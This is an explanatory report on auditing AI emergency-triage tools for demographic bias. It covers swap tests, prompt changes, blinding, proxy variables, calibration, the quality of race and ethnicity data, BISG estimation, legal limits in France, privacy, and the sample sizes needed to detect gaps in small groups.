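Neither larger size nor medical training reliably made a model stable. The researchers didn't test why, but a likely reason is that neither teaches a model which facts to disregard. Medical texts describe many real links between poverty, language and illness, and a larger model may learn more of them. The most stable model had been trained on the triage task itself, using about 117,000 case descriptions labelled with nurses' triage levels, though it may also have learned the nurses' biases.

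That model was the researchers' own, and its advantage may be somewhat overstated. They confirmed its stability in a second test on 245 handbook-style cases, but they reported that its training data also contained 245 handbook-style cases. If the two sets overlap, the second test wasn't independent.

The researchers compared each case with a version that had no extra line, which makes the results harder to interpret. Their own model changed its answer slightly more often after "English" (6.3%) than after a line about needing an interpreter (5.4%), so some changes may be reactions to any added text. Comparing the two added lines is more informative. After "English", the small Qwen model made 14.2% of cases less urgent and 4.8% more urgent. After the line about an interpreter, it made 8.8% less urgent and 17.1% more urgent. It would therefore tend to move children who needed an interpreter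 ahead of English speakers with the same symptoms.

When the added line described a busy night or weekend, the researchers' own model lowered the urgency rating of 10.5% of cases. In a hospital, this would increase undertriage when waits are longest.

**A model's triage levels may stay the same because it responds poorly to any new information.** To check, the researchers added facts that should change the level. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, their own model moved every case to a more urgent level, and the original Qwen model moved 85.8%. For severe pain, the figures were 89.8% and 63.9%. They reported this check only for these two models, so MedLLaMA2's low rate could reflect either fairness or a failure to respond to new information.

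### Race, sex and other traits together

Testing one trait at a time can miss a bias that affects only some combinations. Lee and colleagues wrote 12 versions of each case from a public sample of the Boston records, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 for the same symptoms. Overall, women and men differed by only about 0.1 of a level. No model gave white men the highest average priority.

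In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested a wider range of patient traits by giving nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. They collected 1.7 million answers about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

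Both studies found that models assigned more urgency to some groups that nurses tend to undertriage. Lee and colleagues suspect that this comes from the later stage of training, in which developers teach models how to behave. The extra urgency is a poor correction for undertriage, because a gay man with chest pain gains nothing from a psychiatric assessment he doesn't need, and invasive procedures carry risks.

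These studies tested models older than the ones hospitals can buy today. Their methods remain useful, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a newer model has the same bias or that it has none.

### Changing the instructions

A hospital that finds a bias may first try rewording the model's instructions, for example to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that this usually reduced differences between groups. In GPT-4o-mini, the largest gap between any two groups fell from 0.66 of a level to 0.23. OpenAI's o3-mini, which generates reasoning before its answer, showed no significant differences by race or sex.

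Young and Matthews found the opposite. Step-by-step instructions lowered all five models' agreement with the nurses and raised the flip rate in four. DeepSeek's rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Random flips raise a flip rate but mostly cancel out when Lee and colleagues average the levels for each group. But DeepSeek's net gap also grew, from 4.4 points to 8.6, so random flips don't fully explain the disagreement. The two studies also differed in their models and exact instructions.

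Gemini's flip rate barely changed, at 11.6%, because the model now put 93% of patients at level 1. The researchers think listing the risks made models treat each one as a reason for more urgency. An auditor who sees this result should also check that the scoring software read the final answer and not the number of the first reasoning step.

Telling models to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing its agreement with the nurses, but it raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Any new instruction therefore needs the same tests as a new model.

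### Hiding the patient's details

A hospital could instead delete the name, age and gender before giving the case to the model. A model can't respond to a gender it can't detect, so blinding guarantees a good result on the swap test, apart from random variation. But it can also remove useful information. After blinding, DeepSeek's agreement with the nurses fell from 0.535 to 0.446, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while Gemini's fell only from 0.598 to 0.584.

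Age is the most useful of the three details for triage, so Young and Matthews also tried removing only the name and gender. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.25, compared with 1.00 when they removed age as well. They attributed the remaining bias to age, which is doubtful because the woman and man in each pair were the same age. Also, the full test compared two blinded versions with each other, while the test that kept age compared one blinded version with the original, which still stated the gender. This result doesn't give hospitals a reason to hide age.

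Blinding doesn't remove proxy variables from the text. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 of them on 220 Boston visits with GPT-4o-mini. Zhang wrote a favourable and an unfavourable sentence for each proxy, such as "The patient has had no ED visits in the past year" and one describing several recent visits. For about three-quarters of the proxies, the triage level differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between the two sentences. Some proxies changed the level in the same direction with either sentence, as if the topic mattered more than the meaning.

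Ambulance arrival shows how this could harm a group. The model treated it as a sign of severe illness, and in the Boston records white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level. A model that isn't given race could still put white patients ahead. Deleting the means of arrival would be a crude remedy, since paramedics may have called an ambulance patient in as an emergency. It would be better to measure how much mentioning the ambulance changes the triage level when the rest of the case is identical, and ask clinicians whether that much change is reasonable.

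### Using a language model to examine nurses' decisions

The same technique can examine human triage. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that would copy nurses' biases, so they trained one on half of 144,888 visits to Bordeaux University Hospital to predict the triage level the nurse had assigned. A second model then rewrote the records of the other half with the patient's sex reversed, and the trained model rated both versions.

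The trained model rated the woman less urgent than the man 1.1 percentage points more often than the reverse. When the team repeated the process with Boston records, the gap was 2.2 points. EQUITRIAGE measures the gap in a product a hospital might use, whereas the Bordeaux study uses its model to look for clues about how nurses treated patients.

Gemini's net gap of 1.7 points falls between the Bordeaux and Boston results, and only DeepSeek's is clearly larger. Young and Matthews describe their ratios as much larger than the Bordeaux team's earlier result of about 2.1%, but that result is a net gap, which is a different measure.

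Some evidence suggests that the Bordeaux model picked up a real pattern in the hospital's records. The records included the nurse's sex, and the gap appeared mainly in cases triaged by women. It was close to zero for male nurses, although they had handled far fewer patients. If the gap came from a general bias in the model's earlier training, the nurse's sex shouldn't have mattered much. The team also trained a smaller model only on the hospital's own text. It showed a similar gap for male patients rewritten as women but a smaller one for female patients rewritten as men, so general training may have contributed to the original gap.

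The records can't show whether nurses at the bedside would have treated these patients differently. Guerra-Adames and colleagues acknowledge this and propose asking clinicians to triage the original and rewritten notes again without knowing the patient's sex. They estimate that a 1.1% gap across France would mean about 110,000 extra lower-urgency ratings for women a year, but warn against relying much on this figure in practice.

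The flip rate was higher when the team changed the patient's sex in only part of the record. It was 8.4% when they changed it everywhere, 18.7% when they changed only the text, and 31.9% when they changed only the data field. A record that says "male" in one place and "she" in another tests how a model handles contradictions, so an auditor has to change every mention.

The team also retrained the model on the Boston data after removing all mentions of sex. The average difference between men's and women's predicted levels fell from 0.033 to almost zero, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly. Removing a trait before training may therefore reduce accuracy less than hiding it from a finished model, at least for sex.

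### Stable answers can be wrong

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a tool that could pass a swap test and still be dangerous. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and researchers ran each under 16 conditions that varied the patient's race, gender and other factors, producing 960 answers. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that race and gender had no significant effect, but the tool undertriaged just over half of the emergencies. With only 960 answers, the test could also have missed a small bias.

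Playing down the symptoms in a case made the odds of a changed recommendation nearly 12 times as high, and the change was usually towards less urgent care. This could become a fairness problem even if the tool ignores race. If people in one community tend to describe severe pain as "a bit sore", the tool may send more of them home.

### Some changes are justified

A change in the model's answer can also be correct. Abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman may come from an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. A nurse may reasonably rate her more urgent than a man with the same pain, or expect her to need a pregnancy test and an ultrasound. EQUITRIAGE excluded known pregnancies but kept other abdominal pain, so some of its flips may be medically justified.

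Zhang's proxies have the same weakness. One is a sentence about the patient leaving hospital within the past two weeks, which could point to a complication. Another is about the patient fearing a partner, which may make it unsafe to send them home. The children's audit handled this better by leaving recent hospital stays, ambulance arrival and safety at home out of its main bias figures.

Clinicians should review a sample of the pairs in which the triage level changed. They should first decide whether the swapped detail could justify a different level, without seeing which version the model rated more urgent. They should also consider how the change would affect the patient's care. On the Emergency Severity Index, a move from level 3 to level 4 may only mean that the model expects fewer tests, while on the French scale a less urgent level more directly means a longer target wait.

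### A changed name is not a changed life

When an auditor changes a patient's name from "DeShawn" to "Connor", the medical history, medication list and nurse's description stay the same, although real patients differ in all of these. A Black patient may have fewer recorded diagnoses because he had less access to doctors, or a normal oxygen reading because the oximeter overestimated his oxygen level. Changing his race on paper corrects neither problem, so the model could assign both versions triage level 4 when the real patient needed level 2.

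A flip rate of zero therefore doesn't show that a tool is unbiased. It only rules out a direct response to the detail the auditor changed, in the cases tested. Conversely, a model that responds to patients' names may do little harm in a hospital that never sends it names.

Invented or shortened cases also differ from real ones. The EQUITRIAGE descriptions left out how the patient looked, whether they could walk and how hard they were breathing, all of which a nurse would notice. Perhaps partly for that reason, Gemini assigned only 1.6% of cases to level 1, while nurses had assigned 16.8%. Real notes also contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and scattered clues to identity that a line reading "Race: Black" doesn't reproduce.

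A hospital can make the test more realistic by rewriting its own notes. In the Bordeaux project, an emergency doctor and a doctoral researcher checked 750 rewritten notes. They agreed on 742, and neither classed any note as a failure, though they judged a few rewrites incomplete.

### Good calibration with unequal answers

Young and Matthews also compared hospital admission rates to check whether each triage level meant the same thing for women and men. DeepSeek passed this check, even though it had the strongest bias against women in the swap test. Among patients it put at level 2, the hospital had admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men. At level 3, the hospital had admitted 43% of both. DeepSeek's largest gap at any level was 1.3 percentage points, which tied for the smallest among the five models and was well under the researchers' limit of 3 points.

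A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men arrive with the same mix of illnesses. A model assigns 500 men to level 2 and 500 to level 3. It splits the women the same way, except that it moves 40 borderline women from level 2 down to level 3. The hospital admits 18 of those 40.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 2** | 300 of 500 admitted (60.0%) | 282 of 460 admitted (61.3%) |
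| **Level 3** | 150 of 500 admitted (30.0%) | 168 of 540 admitted (31.1%) |

The admission rates differ by 1.3 points at level 2 and 1.1 points at level 3, so the model passes the calibration check. But 40 women are waiting behind men who are no sicker than they are. The check doesn't detect this because these women are a small share of each level and, as borderline cases, are similar to patients in both levels.

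If doctors also admit women less readily than equally ill men, the women the model wrongly moved down will look less ill in the records, and the calibration gap will shrink further. The swap test avoids that problem because it doesn't use outcomes. For the same reason, the hospital can't use it to determine whether the woman's level or the man's was right.

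## Obtaining reliable demographic data

Unlike a swap test, an audit of real patients requires knowing each patient's demographic group. Nearly every hospital record includes age and sex, but race and ethnicity are often wrong or blank. Vendors may have even less demographic data. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's audit of software that reviews requests for insurers to approve treatment. Race or ethnicity was missing for 86.9% of the 7,166 cases, and only 164 cases involved patients known to be non-white.

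### Where group labels come from

The best source of demographic data is the patient, or a parent if the patient is a young child. Researchers check every other source against these people's answers, although members of the same family don't always agree. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (Cowden, Drake and colleagues, 2025) surveyed families at a children's hospital in Kansas City. For 18 of 96 teenagers, the accompanying adult's answer differed from the teenager's, often only in how precise it was.

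Hospital records should contain patients' own answers, but registration staff in Kansas City sometimes assumed a person's race to avoid an awkward question. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites earlier research which found that clerks who judged by sight, or who had no standard way of asking, undercounted some groups, overcounted others and used "other" too often.

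Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked the parents of 4,333 children in Michigan to choose their child's race and ethnicity from the categories used in their hospital's records. The record matched the parent's answer exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. Merging the categories into five or six broad groups raised the match to between 79% and 88%. When a record listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97% of the time. But the records identified only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents described them as Black. In the system with the lowest share, the records missed 77 of 265 such children, including 38 listed as "other", 16 listed as white and 22 with no race recorded.

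Records are least accurate for people who belong to more than one group. The Kansas City records identified only 35% of them. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, a survey at a children's emergency department, found that the record was wrong for 56 of 206 children, including all 17 whose parents described them as multiracial.

A hospital can also link its records to another source, such as a family doctor's. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) compared four English health datasets with people's own answers in the 2021 census. Of the people listed as White British, at least 96% had described themselves that way in the census. The figure was at least 93% for Bangladeshi people, between 70% and 86% for Black African and Black Caribbean people, and no more than 19% for "Other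 Black". Family doctors' records agreed with the census more often than hospital records did for nearly every group. Linking can spread mistakes, because staff often carry forward an old entry that was a guess.

National figures can't replace a local check. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found that accuracy varied widely between Florida hospitals and therefore advised them not to rely on the state average. A hospital can check its data by asking a few hundred of its own patients, as the Michigan researchers did.

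### How wrong labels change the gap

Suppose a tool undertriages 10% of urgent patients in group A and 20% in group B, but a fifth of the patients recorded as B belong to A. The recorded rate for B is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. If a tenth of the patients recorded as A also belong to B, the recorded rate for A rises to 11% and the gap falls to 7. In general:

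measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of A labels that are wrong − share of B labels that are wrong)

A hospital that has surveyed its own patients can use the formula in reverse. If it measures a gap of 7 points and knows that 10% of the labels for one group and 20% for the other are wrong, it can estimate the true gap as 7/0.7, or 10 points.

The shares in this formula, like the English figures, are shares of the patients recorded in a group. Records can also miss members of a group, which leaves fewer cases from which to estimate the group's rate. The Michigan records rarely labelled a child Black by mistake, so the measured rate for Black children would be barely diluted, but an audit in the worst system would lose 29% of Black children.

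The formula works only if labelling errors are unrelated to triage. Suppose staff guess the ethnicity of confused patients who can't answer, and the tool undertriages 40% of those patients. If the fifth of recorded B patients who really belong to A are all confused patients, the recorded undertriage rate for B rises to 24% and the audit exaggerates the gap.

Mislabelling can also hide a disparity completely. According to *Quality of ethnicity data within Scottish health records and implications of misclassification*, health records had the wrong ethnicity for 5.1% of White Scottish people and 69.1% of Gypsy/Travellers. With census labels, Gypsy/Travellers had a 68% higher risk of severe COVID-19 than White Scottish people. With the health service's labels, their risk appeared 27% lower, and the margin of error ran from 90% lower to about five times as high.

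### When the record is blank

If ethnicity is missing from records at random, the auditor has fewer patients to study but the rates stay about right. Missing entries do more harm when they depend on how sick the patient was. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 urgent patients, and the tool undertriages 10 in A and 20 in B. In each group, half of the undertriaged patients get so much worse in the waiting room that nobody asks their ethnicity. Staff ask everyone else. An auditor who drops the incomplete records excludes the patients the errors harmed most, and finds undertriage of 5 in 95 (5.3%) for A and 10 in 90 (11.1%) for B. The measured gap is under 6 percentage points, when the true gap is 10.

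*Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (Siddiqui, Bouhassira et al., 2023) reports that a Boston hospital had no race on record for 22.7% of intensive care patients who died and 11.5% of those who survived. Some had declined to answer and others were too ill. The researchers searched 258 charts for clues to the patient's race but could identify it in only 14%. Surveys that check the accuracy of race records can also miss very ill patients. *Differences in COVID-19 Hospitalizations by Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* describes a survey in Honolulu that left out patients who were in intensive care or couldn't speak.

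Across emergency departments as a whole, however, the pattern can be reversed. *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* (Dean and Ruddle, 2026) studied 24 million visits in England and found that ethnicity was unknown in 14.9%. It was unknown for 19.1% of patients with minor conditions but only 10.8% of those who needed very urgent care, probably because a longer stay gives staff more chances to ask. An auditor should check local records before assuming either pattern.

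Records that lack the patient's ethnicity also tend to lack other information. In the English data, the patient's destination after the visit was missing 7 percentage points more often when ethnicity was unknown, so an auditor may lack both the ethnic group and the outcome for the same patient.

Whether a patient's ethnicity was recorded depended more on the hospital than on any characteristic of the patient. Among England's acute hospital trusts, the share of visits with unknown ethnicity ranged from 0.24% to 37.2%. A hospital with many missing records can copy the registration process of one with few. It could, for example, ask admitted patients again on the ward or ask their relatives.

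For past visits, the auditor should report patients of unknown ethnicity as a separate group. If their undertriage rate is much higher than everyone else's, comparing only the known groups misses an important disparity. Statistical methods can also estimate missing ethnicity from other information in the record, but they need testing. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity* tested methods on COVID-19 data for which the true values were known. Dropping incomplete records understated the relative infection rate of American Indians and Alaska Natives by a third. One method of estimating the missing values came within about 10% for every group, while another was off by 21% for one group. Preferred language is a weaker clue. *Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language* found that using it in three New York emergency departments cut missing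 race and ethnicity data only from 9.7% to 8.6%.

### Inferring ethnicity from names and addresses

When patients haven't been asked their race or ethnicity, American researchers often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 80% of an area's residents are white and 20% are Black, and a patient's surname is four times as common among Black people as among white people. Multiplying each group's share of the area by the surname's relative frequency in that group gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for white and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for Black, so the patient has a 50% chance of belonging to either group. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives a real example in which a person called Diaz in one California postcode has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance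 of being white.

BISG is much better at estimating the make-up of a large population than at labelling individuals. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested it on Florida voters who had stated their race. It identified 86.8% of white voters but only 48.8% of Black voters, and it tends to misclassify minority residents of wealthy areas as white. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was also given first names, identified 81.7% of the Black voters. A hospital would need a strong legal basis to send patients' names to an outside company, but Dasanaike found that small models a hospital could run itself were also more accurate than BISG.

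Even when the probabilities of each patient's group membership are exactly right, an audit can get the gap between groups wrong. An auditor can put each patient in their most likely group, or split each patient between groups, so that someone with a 70% chance of being in group B counts as 0.7 of a B patient and 0.3 of an A patient. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain the resulting errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness* with two imaginary neighbourhoods. In a triage version of their example, North has 70 urgent patients from group A and 30 from B, South has 30 from A and 70 from B, and the auditor knows only where each patient lives.

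| Actual undertriage rates | True gap (B minus A) | Gap using the likeliest group | Gap using split patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% and B 20% in both neighbourhoods | 10 points | 4 points | 1.6 points |
| Everyone 10% in North and 30% in South | 8 points | 20 points | 8 points |
| In North, A 10% and B 5%; in South, A 30% and B 25% | 3 points | 18 points | 7.2 points |

In the first row, the tool makes more errors on B patients than on their neighbours from A. Splitting patients between the groups assigns some of B's errors to A, so the measured gap almost disappears. In the second row, errors depend only on neighbourhood, perhaps because people in South have fewer past visits on record. Splitting gives the correct gap, but assigning each patient to the most likely group more than doubles it, because everyone in South is counted as B. In the third row, the tool makes slightly fewer errors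 on B patients than on their neighbours, but most B patients live in the area with more errors, and both methods exaggerate the gap.

Splitting each patient across racial groups by estimated probability usually understates the actual gaps between groups. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) tested this on North Carolina voters in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. Splitting gave a gap of 24.1 points, while the team's own method, which uses surnames differently, gave 48.5.

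The newer method assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, surname has no effect of its own on the outcome. This is reasonable for a risk model that never receives names, but doubtful for a language model that reads them, since swap tests have found that some models' outputs change with the patient's name. An auditor of such a model should keep names out of its input or ask patients their ethnicity.

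BISG also depends on US census tables. In September 2026 the government proposed a rule that would prohibit census questions on race and ethnicity, and if it is adopted, the existing tables will gradually go out of date (KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026) discusses the effects on health research). *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) offers a partial substitute that replaces the surname tables with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. This method performed about as well as BISG on American voters and also worked for religious groups in Lebanon.

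### Categories that fail locally

A correct label can still be too broad to show differences within a group. If a tool undertriages 5% of Indian patients and 15% of Vietnamese patients, and the hospital sees equal numbers of each, it will report 10% for "Asian" patients and may find no gap between them and other patients. A hospital can avoid this by recording detailed categories and deciding in the protocol which ones to compare, although the more detailed groups may be too small to analyse. Freed and colleagues also concluded that longer lists of categories leave more room for error.

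Some groups have no category in health records. English hospital records still use the 2001 census categories, which have no entry for Arab people or for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. In the US, the White House budget office's 2024 *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* includes a Middle Eastern or North African category, but federal agencies have until September 2029 to adopt it, according to the law firm Ogletree. Staff may not use the category even where it exists. One Michigan health system already had it, but its records listed 33 of 51 Middle Eastern children as white and only 8 correctly.

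One country's demographic categories also often fit other countries poorly. An American vendor's results for Asian patients are a poor guide to how its tool treats Bangladeshi patients in east London, and American racial categories do not capture caste in India or religious community in Lebanon. A hospital buying a foreign tool should choose its own groups.

Several traits that matter in triage seldom have a reliable field in the record:

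- **Disability.** A diagnosis such as cerebral palsy doesn't show whether the patient can speak or walk. The American Community Survey, a yearly US government survey, has six short questions about difficulty with hearing, seeing, thinking, walking, self-care and going out alone, which a hospital could add to registration.
- **Need for an interpreter.** Interpreter bookings show who got one, and leave out patients who struggled through in English. Staff should ask each patient which language they want to use and whether they need an interpreter.
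- **Housing.** Homeless patients may give the address of a hostel or a relative. A direct question about where the patient slept last night is more reliable.

Millbrook's protocol compares patients by disability and need for an interpreter, so the hospital has to start recording both well before its first audit.

### What auditors can measure in France

French law prohibits most processing of data on racial or ethnic origin. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination could use objective facts about people but couldn't be based on their ethnic origin or race. Inferring ethnicity from names, which Dasanaike suggests overcomes such barriers, may work technically but doesn't avoid the legal restrictions. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait have the same protection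 as data that state it, so a guess based on a patient's surname is still sensitive data. Article 4a of the AI Act permits some bias testing with such data, but a French hospital would need legal advice before relying on it.

A French auditor can still compare patients by age, sex, disability, need for an interpreter and neighbourhood deprivation. The auditor can also compare them by type of health cover, because France has separate schemes for people on low incomes and for undocumented migrants. Country of birth and nationality may also be available, with a proper legal basis. If a tool undertriages patients who need an interpreter, the hospital should correct that whether or not ethnicity is part of the explanation.

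None of these comparisons would show that a tool undertriages Black patients who were born in Lyon, speak French and live on the same streets as white patients. Swap tests can detect some of this bias. An auditor can change "Mathieu" to "Mamadou" in an invented case without processing anyone's ethnicity, and can test nurses with filmed actors, as the American researchers did.

### The privacy objection

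People in an emergency department are ill and often frightened, and it is hard for them to refuse a question from the staff who will treat them. A hospital that records their ethnicity alongside their name, address and diagnosis creates a file that a thief could sell or a future government could misuse. Government misuse has a precedent in 1942, when US authorities used census tables to help round up Japanese Americans. A hospital's promise to use the data only for audits may not bind whoever controls the data later. Patients who distrust that promise may also stay away when they need care.

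Hospitals can't correct disparities they don't measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that less demographic data would leave health officials with less information for improving people's health. Medicare already stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that leaving these data out of death-rate calculations could make thousands of dialysis centres look better or worse without any change in their care.

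The reply is convincing only for a hospital that runs audits and acts on them. If a hospital collects ethnicity data for years and never analyses them, its patients bear the risk without any benefit. Hospitals can reduce the risk by having staff ask about ethnicity after triage, explain why and accept a refusal. They can also store the answers apart from the clinical notes, so that neither the triage nurse nor the tool receives them, and let only the people running the audit link the two.

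## Measuring small groups at a single site

A hospital can have too few seriously ill patients from a small ethnic group to tell whether its triage tool underrates how urgently they need care, even if it records every patient's ethnicity correctly. The undertriage rate is calculated only from patients who needed urgent care, and most people in an emergency department don't need it.

### How many patients an audit needs

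Suppose a tool undertriages 10% of urgent patients in general and 15% of those in one ethnic minority. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of urgent patients needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, an audit needs n patients in each group, where n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)². The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The term in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance. With rates of 15% and 10%, n is 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 683.

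If the comparison group is very large, its rate hardly varies by chance, so its term in the formula is close to zero. The small group then needs 7.85 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 400 urgent patients.

That is still a lot. If 5% of visits are truly urgent and the minority makes 4% of all visits, only 0.2% of visits (0.05 × 0.04) are urgent visits by someone from that group. Finding 400 of them takes 200,000 visits, which is more than three years' work for a department with 60,000 visits a year. Here is how long the same department would need to detect other gaps, again with 80% power:

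| Urgent patients in the small group | Time to collect them | Smallest gap above 10% the audit can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 months | 18 points |
| 100 | 10 months | 12 points |
| 200 | 20 months | 8 points |
| 400 | 3 years 4 months | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 8 years 4 months | 3 points |

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, ran a similar calculation on artificial patient records with disparities they had built in. The average gap in error rates between age groups was 11 points, but the gap wasn't statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 patients with the disease, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Hospitals should follow Roy and colleagues' recommendation to publish the smallest detectable gap beside every measured one.

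Data on small groups is already scarce when developers build the tool. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model for kidney injury, for which a common formula recommends at least 511 patients, about 13 of whom would be Asian. The full dataset of 20,413 people had only 508 Asian patients. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* instead makes acceptable performance in every patient group one of the targets for choosing a sample size.

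### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean fair

With 200 urgent patients in the small group, an audit has about an even chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 15% and 10%. If many hospitals ran this audit on the same unfair tool, about half would report no significant difference between groups, and a vendor could truthfully quote any of those reports.

Smaller samples give less certain estimates. If a tool undertriages none of 20 urgent patients, its true undertriage rate could still be as high as 14%. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* tested a correction meant to narrow a gap between age groups, but the oldest group had only 9 to 13 people with diabetes in each test set, so a change in one person's result moved that group's score by 8 to 11 points. In five random splits of the data, the correction narrowed the gap three times, widened it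 once and made no difference once.

Roller and colleagues tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its AUPRC was 0.56 for Asian patients and 0.62 for white patients, and they found no significant difference. Asian patients made up 2% of the data, so the lack of a significant difference is very weak evidence that the model works equally well for them.

In large groups, by contrast, even small gaps can be statistically significant. With 20,000 urgent patients of each sex, a gap of 0.6 points would be significant, but few hospitals would change a tool because of it.

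### Testing against a set limit

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap until the data show otherwise, while an equivalence test starts by assuming the gap is too large. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that, with the usual 5% error rate, a model passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the limit. More data then help a fair model pass, whereas in an ordinary test they make a trivial gap more likely to count against it.

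Millbrook's 3-point limit applies only to groups that do worse than other patients, so the tool passes only if the upper end of the gap's 90% interval is below 3 points. In the first year, 28 of the 200 seriously ill patients who needed an interpreter were undertriaged, which gave a gap of 4 points. The interval runs from about 0 to 8 points, so the tool doesn't pass.

Millbrook would not have passed even if the rates had been equal. If staff had undertriaged 20 of the 200 patients, matching the 10% rate for everyone else, the interval would have run from −3.5 to 3.5 points. With no true gap, Millbrook would need about 620 such patients for an 80% chance of passing, and it would take three years to see that many. If the true gap were 1 point, well within the limit, it would need about 1,500.

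Some auditors start with the opposite assumption, that the gap is within the limit. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which fails a model only on strong evidence that the gap is larger. Millbrook's tool wouldn't fail this test, because a true gap of 1 or 2 points could easily have produced the same figures. Data from the same 200 patients therefore can't establish whether the tool is fair, and the choice of starting assumption determines who benefits from the lack of data.

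The right choice depends on what the hospital will do with the result. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the auditor mainly wants to avoid false accusations, from screening, where the priority is to catch a problem as it emerges. A hospital that wants a refund from a vendor should have strong evidence of a violation. It needs much less evidence to justify reading 28 charts. The tool should pass the equivalence test before the hospital tells patients that it treats groups equally.

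*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* sets a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap between groups. The software passes if the interval for the gap lies inside the limit and fails if it lies wholly outside. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The gap between women and men was half a point, with an interval from −1.7 to 0.7, so the software passed for sex. For race, the first interval ran from −4.8 to 3.7, just inside the limit, but the test had only 51% power. After the company adjusted for the type of case and the patient's sex, the interval extended to 5.5, past the limit, and the company correctly called the result inconclusive. The limit was generous, though. The software made errors in about 6% of cases, so a group with nearly twice that error rate could have been within the limit.

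### More time and more hospitals

Collecting data for longer is the simplest way to include more patients, but it is a poor choice if the tool is harming people in the meantime. The vendor may also replace the model before the audit has enough data. Repeat visits add less information than their number suggests, because five visits by one patient with the same heart condition still provide data on only one person.

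Pooling results across departments is faster. Ten departments like the one in the table would collect data on 400 urgent patients from the group in four months. They would need the same version of the tool, the same cut-offs and the same reference standard, but they wouldn't have to share records. In *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2024), three Korean hospitals converted their data to a common format so that each could run the same analysis and exchange only the results.

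Even large studies can have too few patients from small groups. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis risk model, in use at 731 hospitals by August 2025, on 227,091 visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. A year of data from one of the four, MetroHealth in Cleveland, included 30 Asian patients with sepsis. All four together had 198. If the model caught 60% of these cases, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way at MetroHealth and 7 for the four combined.

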